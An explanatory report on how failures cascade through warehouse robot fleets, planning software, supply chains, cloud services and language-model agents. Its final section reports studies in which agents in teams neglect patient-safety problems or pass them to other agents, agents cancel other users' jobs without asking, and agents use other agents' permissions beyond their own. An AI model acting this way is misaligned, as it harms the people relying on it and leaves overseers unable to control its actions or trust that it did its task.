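With 5 carriers waiting, service takes 1 unit of time on average, and with 30 it takes 1.54. If a new carrier arrives every 1.54 units, a queue shorter than 30 tends to shrink, while a longer one tends to grow, which slows service further. This tipping point is about 140 carriers if one arrives every 2 units, but only about 12 if one arrives every 1.25. A brief stoppage might therefore start a lasting jam on a busy day even if it would clear on a quiet one. When Kuckling and colleagues simulated their queue, it broke down at roughly one arrival every 1.54 units.

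The second model, which they call a population model, sorts robots into three groups. Some work alone (s), some share space with others (g), and some are blocked (f). The three groups add up to the fleet size, and two equations describe how they change:

change in s = −2k1 × s² − k2 × s × g − k3 × s × f + k4 × g

change in f = 2k5 × g² + k6 × g × f − k7 × f

In the first equation, robots working alone start sharing space when they meet robots from any group, and the last term accounts for robots that go back to working alone. In the second, robots sharing space block each other or run into robots that are already blocked, and the last term accounts for blocked robots that become free.

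The term k6 × g × f makes jams grow, because blocked robots block others. With the published rates, once the numbers settle, an average of one sharing robot corresponds to an average of 0.6 blocked robots, two to 6, and two and a half to more than 37. Blocked robots also get in the way of those working alone, which adds to the sharing group and leads to more blocked robots.

This feedback can create two stable states at one fleet size. With the lower of the two values that Kuckling and colleagues tried for k1, the equations for 40 robots give one stable state with about 39 robots working alone and almost none blocked, and another with about 15 working alone and 23 blocked. An unstable balance with about 6 blocked robots lies between them. The fleet recovers from a small disturbance, but one that pushes it past this balance leaves it jammed.

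A fleet of 37 to 46 robots can settle into either smooth running or a jam. If an operator adds robots to a smoothly running fleet one at a time, the jam becomes the only stable state at the 47th, and the number of robots working alone falls from about 44 to 11. To clear the jam, the operator would have to cut the fleet to 36, not just remove the 47th robot. Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis. It also explains how a jam can outlast its trigger. If a broken robot blocks enough others to push the fleet past the balance point, the rest go on blocking each other after a technician removes it.

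Near the critical size, the model also takes an extremely long time to settle. A fleet in a condition that would eventually lead to collapse could run well for its whole working life, or it could run well for weeks and then stop.

These results follow from equations whose rates do not come from any warehouse. If k1 is five times higher, the number of robots working alone still falls steeply once the fleet exceeds 31, but each fleet size has only one stable state, so there is no hysteresis. Operators would need to measure the rates on their own floors to find out which case applies.

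### What later simulations add

More recent work finds the same collapse and shows how much it depends on the planner and the floor plan. In *Stress-Relief Annealing*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a widely used layout with 240 shelves and 22 workstations, in which a few shelves received far more visits than the rest. The planner searched for collision-free routes several steps ahead. With 175 robots, the median run completed 5.4 tasks per step. With 200, eight of ten runs ended below 1 task per step, and with 250 or more, every run ended below 0.4.

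On the same floor, a planner that used priority rules to choose one step at a time avoided the collapse. Its throughput levelled off at about 4.4 tasks per step and stayed there up to 400 robots. In *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, Arita and Okumura (2026) explain that a searching planner explores alternatives and replans for each conflict, so frequent conflicts can slow it severely or make it fail. Rule-based planners, they add, keep producing valid moves but tend to send many robots the same way, because each choice looks best for the individual robot. Luo and colleagues found that the rule-based planner did deadlock in a warehouse twice as long and wide, starting at 1,200 robots.

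The floor plan also limits what a planner can achieve. In the original layout, about 14 per cent of trips cross the busiest square. Luo and colleagues estimated from runs of the searching planner that one square can take at most 0.73 crossings per step, which limits the whole warehouse to about 5 tasks per step (0.73 divided by 0.139). Their program moved shelves to cut the busiest square's share to about 6 per cent, which raised the limit to 12 tasks per step. In the new layout, the searching planner failed in one of 50 runs with 300 robots and in 12 of 50 with 350.

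That margin disappeared easily in two of their tests. When the program minimised travel distance alone, it packed the popular shelves into a central band, and all 100 runs with 250 or 300 robots collapsed. Pursuing shorter trips, a sensible goal for whoever places the stock, caused these jams. In the other test, the workstations on the left received twice as many visits as those on the right, and even the improved layouts collapsed at 300 robots. A shift in orders could therefore jam a previously stable fleet, even if no robot breaks down and none is added.

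*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) tested a learned policy trained on small maps with roughly a hundred robots each. The table shows the policy's throughput, in tasks per step, on a larger warehouse map. OnlineGGO is a rival planner that adjusts its route costs to the traffic. A contested group is a set of robots linked by competition for the same squares.

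| Robots | Choe's policy, least computing | Choe's policy, most computing | OnlineGGO | Largest contested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 50 |
| 800 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 315 |
| 900 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 456 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 676 |

In training, the largest contested group had about four robots on average. It had 14 in a fleet of 600, and grew from 50 to more than 300 as the fleet went from 700 to 800. By then one robot's choice could affect others on the far side of the building, which had not occurred in training. More computing per move recovered part of the loss, so some of the collapse came from settling conflicts too hastily. The throughput figures are averages over 24 runs, so they could hide the kind of split that Kuckling and colleagues found.

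Choe also ran 10,000 robots on street maps of Berlin and Paris for 10,000 steps, compared with 2,500 steps in the main test. Some trained versions of the policy maintained their throughput. With others, trained the same way from a different random start, jams slowly built up in areas like large dead ends and never cleared. Versions retrained with smaller learning steps towards the end of training did not have this problem. As with bursting in adaptive controllers, a system could pass a short acceptance test and fail later.

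### Rules, aisles and breakdowns in small fleets

These simulations use hundreds or thousands of robots, but small fleets can also lose throughput when vehicles block each other. In 2020, Müller and colleagues simulated a warehouse with three to nine driverless vehicles. Müller reports the results in the thesis, then trains robots to handle deadlocks themselves. The simulation compared three policies. Prevention rules out deadlocks by design, for example with one-way aisles or a limit of one vehicle per aisle. Avoidance checks the traffic before letting a vehicle into a section where it could meet another head-on. Detection and recovery lets deadlocks form, then reverses or reroutes one of the vehicles.

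The first series covered 252 combinations of policy, layout, fleet size and aisle length, with ten eight-hour runs for each. No policy performed best under all conditions. In one layout, throughput under prevention fell sharply once the fleet exceeded five to seven vehicles, because each additional vehicle made waiting times longer. Avoidance performed better there, particularly with long aisles and many vehicles. Layouts with one-way aisles, which make deadlocks easy to prevent, performed worse overall than those with two-way aisles.

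Deadlock detection and recovery often reduced waiting, especially in aisles of 30 or 45 metres, but the vehicles drove further. Over eight hours the software resolved hundreds of deadlocks, and each required a detour of about 20 metres, which added kilometres of driving and more wear.

In 2021 Müller and colleagues added breakdowns to the simulation, with five to ten vehicles, three levels of availability and repair times of 5, 30 or 120 minutes. Vehicles with the same availability can break down at very different rates, depending on how long repairs take. A vehicle that is available 91 per cent of the time runs for about 50 minutes between breakdowns if each repair takes five minutes, and for about 20 hours if each takes two hours.

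Avoidance gave the highest throughput in all the breakdown scenarios. With 99 per cent availability and five-minute repairs, it moved up to 120 loads an hour with seven vehicles, more than prevention managed with ten. Detection and recovery came close when breakdowns were short and rare, but fell clearly behind at 91 per cent availability with two-hour repairs, probably because a vehicle stopped in an aisle for two hours keeps forcing the others into detours. Müller and colleagues simulated one fleet under one control system, so every vehicle followed the same policy.

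### Two fleet managers on one floor

Many plants have no such single control system. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation*, a Bosch research poster by van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, reports that industrial sites operate several fleets under independent fleet managers. In *A novel deadlock control algorithm for a heterogeneous fleet*, a Delft master's thesis, Rathi (2023) writes that if two vehicles under separate managers meet on the same path, neither can resolve the deadlock. Rathi proposes putting all the vehicles under one traffic manager.

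Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates robots from different makers. In the forum thread *Robots Continue Moving with Conflict Plan After Negotiation Forfeit, Creating Safety Concerns*, a user named alex-roba asked why robots keep driving after the software fails to settle which one goes first. A developer, mxgrey, replied in February 2025 that this was deliberate, because stopping a robot risked cascading delays for every robot whose schedule depended on it. The developer added that suppliers had given assurances that their robots would avoid collisions and keep a safe distance, and that the Open-RMF developers expected the robots to settle some conflicts by themselves.

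The developers changed their minds after seeing the robots in deployment. Robots resolved their own conflicts only where they had a great deal of room, and conflicts were hardest to settle once two robots stood face to face. Letting them drive on and sorting out the problem later caused more delay than it prevented. This is one developer's account, without figures, but it comes from working sites and contradicts the design the same team had chosen.

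Few studies have measured this problem. Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*, knew of only one earlier study of centrally planned fleets that share space with people or machines the planner does not control. They gave their planner maps of how these people and machines usually move, and conflicts fell by up to 55 per cent with little effect on throughput. However, each person or machine in their problem follows its own path. A second fleet manager would change its routes in response to the first fleet's new ones, so the map could go out of date, just as a learning controller's data does when its neighbour is also learning.

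A single coordinator does not guarantee good throughput either. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026) reports a three-day simulation of 300 robots of different types under central control. The paper's method reached about 50 tasks a minute within ten hours, while two alternatives stayed below about 25 in that time. New tasks arrived at 80 a minute, more than any method could handle, so the comparison applies to permanently overloaded floors.

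In the invented distribution centre, the two fleet managers exchange positions but not routes or reasons for stopping. Suppose a Fleet A robot breaks down in the central aisle. Fleet A's manager receives the fault code and diverts its other robots through a side aisle. Fleet B's manager receives only the robot's position, which has stopped changing. It holds its own robots for 30 seconds in case the obstacle moves, then sends them into the same side aisle from the other end. TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces* describes a proposed protocol in which a stationary robot would signal whether it was about to move, so that others could decide whether to wait or reroute.

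At a crossing in the side aisle, robot A1 waits for A2, A2 waits for B1, B1 waits for B2, and B2 waits for A1. Fleet A's software records that A1 is waiting for A2 and that A2 is waiting for an obstacle. Fleet B's software records that B1 is waiting for B2 and that B2 is waiting for an obstacle. Each record therefore shows a short queue instead of the ring. *Distributed Collision-free Protocol for AGVs in Industrial Environments* (2011) makes the general point that vehicles with partial information can detect a local deadlock, but only a central system can identify every deadlock on the floor. If both fleets' software replans after the same waiting time, the four robots may back away together and return together, which turns the deadlock into a livelock.

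The order-release optimiser has no data on congestion, so it again responds to idle picking stations by releasing more orders, which makes the jam worse. In one large test case from *Robotic warehousing operations* (2024), a plan that ignored congestion had a predicted throughput of 287 but achieved only 230 when the evaluation included congestion. A plan that allowed for congestion had a predicted throughput of 258 and achieved 256. In the distribution centre, each missed target would leave the next plan with more orders waiting and less time before six o'clock. Even if a technician removed the broken robot within minutes, both fleets could still be blocked, and the optimiser would keep sending robots into the aisle.

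## How does a wrong forecast or an overloaded server spread through planning systems?

A wrong number in a planning system is harder to spot than a jammed aisle because it looks like any other number. The next program uses it to produce a plan that also looks normal. An error in a motor reading can reach the company's stock orders this way without any program crashing.

### One false alarm in the distribution centre

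Suppose the owners of the invented distribution centre have fixed the order-release optimiser, so it now gets the true number of working Fleet A robots from the fleet manager. They have also added a program that forecasts demand and orders stock. One morning, a draught from an open loading door cools the thermometer that measures the hall's air temperature. The maintenance model judges each motor by how much warmer it is than the air, so every motor now seems to be overheating.

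1. The maintenance model withdraws twelve healthy Fleet A robots within minutes. Motors rarely fail a dozen at a time, so a rule that a person must approve more than three withdrawals an hour would have stopped the error here.
2. With 48 robots, the optimiser can't ship every order by six. It keeps the orders whose goods are close to the picking stations and postpones the rest until the next day. None of the twelve robots has reported a fault code, so the optimiser could have asked a technician for confirmation before it postponed anything.
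3. Fleet A's manager reroutes the remaining robots to the nearby shelves, and they crowd into two aisles. A limit on the number of robots per aisle, covering both fleets, would have prevented a jam.
4. The stock program treats shipments as demand. Customers order 100 kettles on both days, but the centre ships 70 on the first and 130 on the second. The program orders 58 kettles from the supplier after the first day and 142 after the second. A forecast based on customers' orders would have stayed at 100.
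5. Technicians replace the twelve motors, and the maintenance records list twelve prevented breakdowns. When the supplier retrains the maintenance model on those records, the false alarm counts as a success. A bench test of the old motors would have kept the error out of the training data.

The repair to the optimiser was correct, but it also let the maintenance model's mistakes affect the order plan. Most of the checks need information from another product, such as the fleet manager's fault codes or the sales system's orders, so a supplier could not add them alone. The checks also have drawbacks. For example, if a bad batch of motors really were failing, the limit on withdrawals would leave some dangerous robots running until somebody approved the remaining withdrawals.

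### Models that depend on other models

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how machine-learning models become entangled. In one example, the correction cascade, a team needs a slightly different answer from the one an existing model gives, so it trains a second model to correct the first. Another team may then build a third model on top of the second. Eventually, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

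Suppose a forecasting model predicts sales of 90 for a product that sells 100, and the ordering software has learned to multiply the forecast by 10/9, so it orders the right amount. If the forecasting supplier then fixes its model, the forecast rises to 100 and the order to 111. If the ordering supplier instead removes the multiplier, the order falls to 90. The order stays at 100 only if both suppliers make their changes together.

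The forecasting supplier may not know that the multiplier exists. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge, perhaps by reading it from a log file. They recommend access controls to prevent this, and also suggest giving each dependent system a frozen copy of the output until somebody has tested the new version, though a frozen copy can go out of date. Two models can also influence each other without a data link, through their effects on the world. The maintenance model and the optimiser do this whenever extra traffic heats the motors.

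Retraining the ordering software after every change to the forecast would fix the problem in the invented example, but retraining does not always work. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a vision system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and two others use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues reduced the distance model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and then retrained the detectors. The car detector's score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8. The pedestrian score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the same detector design but stayed about the same with a second design.

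Car detection probably dropped because the new distance model was more accurate close to the camera but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The new model should have helped with pedestrians, since that test only counted people within 20 metres, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on nearby pedestrians alone, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. A warehouse could have the same problem if its demand forecast became more accurate on average but less accurate for the few bulky products that fill most of the space.

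*From Outcomes to Components* (2026) measures how often errors cancel each other in 114 changes that language models proposed to travel-demand figures. Each proposal selected some journeys and a factor by which to scale them. In six cases, or about one in twenty, correcting either the selection or the factor alone made the result worse, while correcting both improved it. In 76 cases, correcting one part increased the benefit of correcting the other.

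Nobody may notice for days when a system keeps running but its output gets worse. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in software that combines several AI components, mostly built around language models. In 51 per cent of them, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one company, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed documents but not the corresponding model that processed users' questions. The software gave fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

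None of these systems ran a plant, and the 53 incidents from private companies came from only a few organisations. A warehouse has some protection that a document search lacks, because somebody eventually counts the stock, but the supplier may have shipped several days of wrong orders by then.

### How orders grow along a supply chain

The kettle orders swung more widely than the shipments, and the next company in the chain would probably widen the swings further. This is order amplification, often called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined that name after noticing that sales of Pampers nappies were fairly steady, while orders from retailers fluctuated and orders from wholesalers fluctuated even more.

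*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) gives a minimum size for the effect, and their companion chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, derives it. In the model, a retailer forecasts demand as the average over the last p periods. New stock takes L periods to arrive, so in the simplest case the retailer's target stock is L times the forecast. Every period, the retailer orders enough to replace what it sold and adjust its stock to the new target.

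If the latest demand is one unit higher than the demand that drops out of the average, the forecast rises by 1/p and the target by L/p. The order is therefore:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier

The stock program in the distribution centre follows this rule with L = 2 days and p = 5 days. After a day with 70 shipments, it orders 1.4 × 70 − 0.4 × 100, or 58 kettles.

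Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much the orders fluctuate. If demand in each period is independent of the others, the two terms contribute in proportion to the squares of their weights, (1 + L/p)² and (L/p)². Adding these gives the formula for the bound:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If a retailer forecasts demand from a moving average of the last five periods (p = 5) and has a lead time of two periods (L = 2), the variance of its orders is at least 2.12 times the variance of demand. The typical swing in orders is therefore at least about 46 per cent larger than the swing in demand. The ratio is exactly 2.12 in the simplest case, and may be higher if the retailer also adjusts its safety stock according to recent forecast errors.

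Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler and a manufacturer all follow this rule with the same L and p. If the wholesaler and manufacturer see only the orders they receive, the bound grows by the same factor at each stage. If all three forecast from the final customers' demand, L in the formula becomes the total lead time up to that stage, which is 4 for the wholesaler and 6 for the manufacturer.

| Orders placed by | Minimum ratio, orders only | Exact ratio, orders only | Exact ratio, shared demand |
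|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Manufacturer | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

The exact ratios come from applying the ordering rule at every stage. Without shared data, the ratios exceed the bound because each company also reacts to the previous company's corrections. If customers buy 10 extra units in a single period, the manufacturer first orders 27 more than usual, then 24 fewer than usual five periods later, and 7 more than usual five periods after that. With shared demand data, it orders 22 more and then 12 fewer.

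Sharing information reduces the amplification of changes in demand along a supply chain but doesn't remove it, even when every company uses the same data, forecasting method and ordering rule. If customers buy 10 extra units, every company can see the increase but can't tell whether it will happen again. The manufacturer has to prepare for all the stock the chain would need if it did.

Slower forecasts can help more than shared data. If each company averages the last 20 periods instead of the last 5, the minimum ratio for the manufacturer drops from 9.5 to 1.8, even if they share no data. However, the companies then take longer to respond to a real change in demand. A company that never changed its target stock would add no amplification, but it would run out of stock whenever demand rose permanently.

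The model assumes that demand has a stable average and that a company can return surplus stock free of charge. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that free returns made little difference. The model leaves out other causes of amplification, including bulk orders, price promotions and the inflated orders that customers place when they expect a shortage. It applies to any buyer that uses the rule, whether a clerk, a formula or a language-model agent. Chen and colleagues also showed that a retailer who allows for a trend in demand will place more variable orders even if no trend exists. A machine-learning forecaster that found trends in random noise would presumably have the same effect.

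### Overload that outlasts its cause

A server fault can stop a manufacturer's plants, as one did at Toyota in 2023. When the problem is overload, restoring the server to normal may not end the disruption, because the programs that depend on it usually repeat unanswered requests, which adds to the load.

In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a common form, the retry storm, in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. Their server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Another program forwards the requests and resends any unanswered request every four steps.

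The server has room for only 5 extra requests per step, which 20 overdue requests can fill if each is resent every four steps. After a small surge, the server clears the backlog. A larger surge delays answers so much that repeats fill the queue, and the server spends much of its time on requests it has already answered. The backlog then keeps growing, even though customers are again sending only 30 new requests per step.

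Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the order and timing of the work matter more than turning away some of the requests, the usual response to overload. Their simulated failure disappears without a faster server if the forwarding program waits longer after each unsuccessful attempt. It can also disappear if the same server answers new requests before repeats, which avoids the longer waits.

The outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, in October 2025 followed this pattern. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to several copies of a program that updates network addresses. AWS ran the copies independently to make the service more reliable. One copy fell behind and, as programmed, overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, also as programmed, then deleted the old set as out of date, which left a major database with no address.

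Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after more than two and a half hours. During that time, the software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them, and it now tried to renew them all. There were so many that some expired before it could finish, and it had to queue them again. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". It continued until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management software at 4:14, and the last registrations returned by 5:28. The resulting backlog delayed network updates for new machines, which made health checks fail on working equipment. Automatic safeguards removed that equipment from service until engineers disabled the safeguards.

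The disruption probably also reached warehouses. GeekWire reported that Amazon's fulfilment systems run on AWS and quoted a worker who had spent ten hours waiting for the system to come back online. The post does not reveal which part of the outage stopped work in that building.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures as rare overall but common among widely reported cloud outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 cases at 11 organisations, in which repeated requests were the most common factor keeping the failures going. According to that study, at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. These figures cover data centres, and this report has no comparable count for factories, but a warehouse that runs its planning software in the cloud shares the risk.

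Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming company that involved no growing queue of requests. A management program kept a minimum number of servers active and used regular signals from them to tell which were working. When some servers crashed, the remaining ones became overloaded and began to miss their signals, so the program put those servers to sleep and woke others to replace them. Sleep took effect immediately but waking was slow, so even fewer servers shared the load in the meantime, and they missed their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

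The proposed repair delays every sleep command until the replacement servers are awake. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified model of the incident, in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. A similar rule in the distribution centre would keep warm robots in service until replacements had reached the floor, which would break the loop of withdrawals, crowding and warm motors. But an overloaded computer does little harm while it waits, whereas a robot with a failing motor might stop in the central aisle or injure somebody.

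In both cases, each part acts to restore its own normal state, and this pushes another part out of its normal state. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a closed ring of such effects a metastable fault, and they proved that a system whose parts could all settle together can have a metastable failure only if it contains one of these rings. An engineer who checks every pair of connected parts in such a system and finds no ring can therefore rule out metastable failure. A ring does not make failure inevitable, since the parts can still settle if the timing is good.

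The proof covers only the connections in the engineer's model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention a data centre where the air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A safety program put the machine to sleep, but the program that assigned work treated it as idle and sent it more, so it stayed hot. This feedback loop passed through heat, which software designers rarely include in their models. Loops in a warehouse can also pass through floor space, as in the jams where blocked robots block others.

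### When two networks need each other

Network models estimate how much of a large system survives a failure when many of its parts depend on each other. The best-known example, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), was motivated by the 2003 blackout in Italy. Power stations there were controlled through a communications network that itself needed electricity.

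The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest group of working nodes in its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network can isolate others in it. The partners of the removed and isolated nodes then fail, which breaks up the second network and causes more failures in the first. This repeats until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

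For two very large random networks with an average of k links per node, the final result follows from one equation. Here, S is the share of nodes in the first network that survive the initial failure, and G is the share still working at the end:

G = S × (1 − e^(−k × G))²

A single network has the same equation without the square. With four links per node, a single network keeps some working core as long as more than 25 per cent of its nodes survive, and the core shrinks gradually to nothing as the surviving share falls to that level. Two dependent networks need about 61.4 per cent. If 65 per cent of their nodes survive at first, 46 per cent still work at the end. If 62 per cent survive, 37 per cent still work, but if 61 per cent survive, none do. Testing either network alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much damage the pair can withstand, and a small increase in damage near the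 threshold can turn a partial failure into a total one.

A plant manager cannot use the 61.4 per cent figure as a safety limit, because few plants meet its assumptions. The equation applies to very large networks with random links and one-to-one dependencies. The distribution centre has only a hundred robots and a handful of programs that somebody connected deliberately. Its dependencies are not one-to-one because its systems share a server room, where a single failure could stop the building with 99 per cent of its equipment intact.

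Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. Its nodes fail completely and immediately, but a robot that loses contact can keep driving for a while, and a packing line with twenty minutes of boxes in front of it could keep running during a ten-minute stoppage upstream. People can also repair a machine or take over a task by hand before the next part fails, as Morrisons did when it lost its warehouse software.

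A model of a factory would have to include these buffers, repair times and shared servers, and its threshold would change with each of them. It would also have to represent machines that slow down instead of stopping. In the false alarm at the distribution centre, every program kept running and every network link stayed up, so a model that counts only failed nodes would have recorded no cascade.

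## Do agents built on language models add new ways to fail?

The programs in the distribution centre exchange numbers and fixed codes, while agents built on language models can also exchange ordinary sentences. In 2026, companies use these agents mostly in planning, maintenance and business software, at least one level above the equipment.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups on behalf of Australia's industry department. They report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that organisations often run several agents but rarely connect them deliberately. The sectors they name do not include manufacturing.

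*AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025) tests whether agents can handle maintenance work such as monitoring a machine's condition or scheduling its repairs. The best model on the published 2026 leaderboard, GPT-4.1, completed about 65 per cent of the tasks, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so newer models may do much better.

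A few projects bring language-model agents closer to factory machines. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) cites a physical shop floor where each machine has its own agent, and the agents negotiate in ordinary language over which machine takes a job. A more cautious approach keeps agents away from live equipment. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026), they study records of a simulated plant and rewrite the rules that schedule its production and vehicles. An engineer can then test the finished rules like any other code.

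### Messages, permissions and shared models

A conventional controller sends a value in a fixed format, and the receiving program rejects anything else. Agents that write to each other in sentences can leave out a detail without either noticing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form, the blank field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

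Agents can also use each other's permissions in ways that engineers did not plan. A conventional controller can move only the equipment connected to it, but an agent can send a request to another agent, which tends to treat the request as authorised. A maintenance agent without permission to stop the packing conveyor could therefore stop it by sending a request to an agent that has permission.

If several agents run on the same model, an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others, which is a common-cause failure. A checking agent that uses the same model therefore offers little protection. Using a second model helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

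Agents that make the same choice at the same time can cause trouble even when each choice is reasonable. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. With one of the models, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group also received the same number in its instructions, but rose to 7.3 when each agent received a different number. Across all groups, agents requested the most popular resource about equally often in both cases, but the different numbers stopped whole groups from all making the same choice at once. Two robot fleets that keep backing away and returning at the same moment have a similar problem, and different waiting times would help them for the same reason. This remedy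 does not always work, because another of the models chose the same resource whatever number it received.

Analysts have tried to sort these failures into types. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list six for organisations that control all their own agents:

- errors that pass from agent to agent
- misunderstandings between agents
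- similar models that fail on the same inputs
- agents that adopt the majority's view instead of checking it
- wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or intends
- goals that make sense for each agent but produce a poor result for the group

Process engineers would recognise the first and last of these from ordinary control loops. Conformity is newer, since a thermostat does not change its reading to match other thermostats.

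The 2026 framework separates miscoordination, in which agents misunderstand each other at a handover, from propagation, in which an error or false belief spreads from one agent to another. This is similar to the distinction between an interaction failure and a cascade. The framework treats a shared model as a condition that makes propagation more likely, not as a separate common cause. Reid and colleagues also sort systems by who governs them. A warehouse operator may control all its own agents, but once its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, no single company can inspect or correct both. Neither work measures how often any of these failures occur.

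### When every agent does only its own part

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

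No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which already brought the average cost to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work into eight parts for a team of eight coding agents. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic.

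With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task.

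To find the reason, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records. On the sepsis task, team members were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to notice that it endangered patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. Some passed the problem to another agent or explained it away. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in human bystanders since the 1960s. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after a statistical adjustment for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. These differences explained the gap less well on the news task. The model that read the records knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgement even though it had to support every finding with a quotation.

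Making one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, and letting it change any part, helped in most cases. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with written safety requirements. With both, teams matched a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of a single agent for every model except one, which remained 8 points behind. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models.

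Ordinary controllers never monitor anything outside their own task, and plant engineers know this. People who see an agent raise an alarm when it works alone may expect it to do the same in a team, but on the sepsis task it often did not.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The teams in that experiment had shared goals. In a plant with several suppliers, each agent may serve a different customer or department. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this case in 77 scenarios where users competed for something scarce. It compared one agent serving all the users with separate agents for each user that could message each other. The table shows results for two Claude models. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing an appointment. The other figures are percentages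 of the best possible result.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, where the agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often.

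When the separate agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a plant manager who looked only at total output might never discover the interference.

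In the group bookings, agents often acted before they had read their messages. In at least 94 per cent of runs, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs without any change, 46 per cent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded. When software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73 per cent succeeded.

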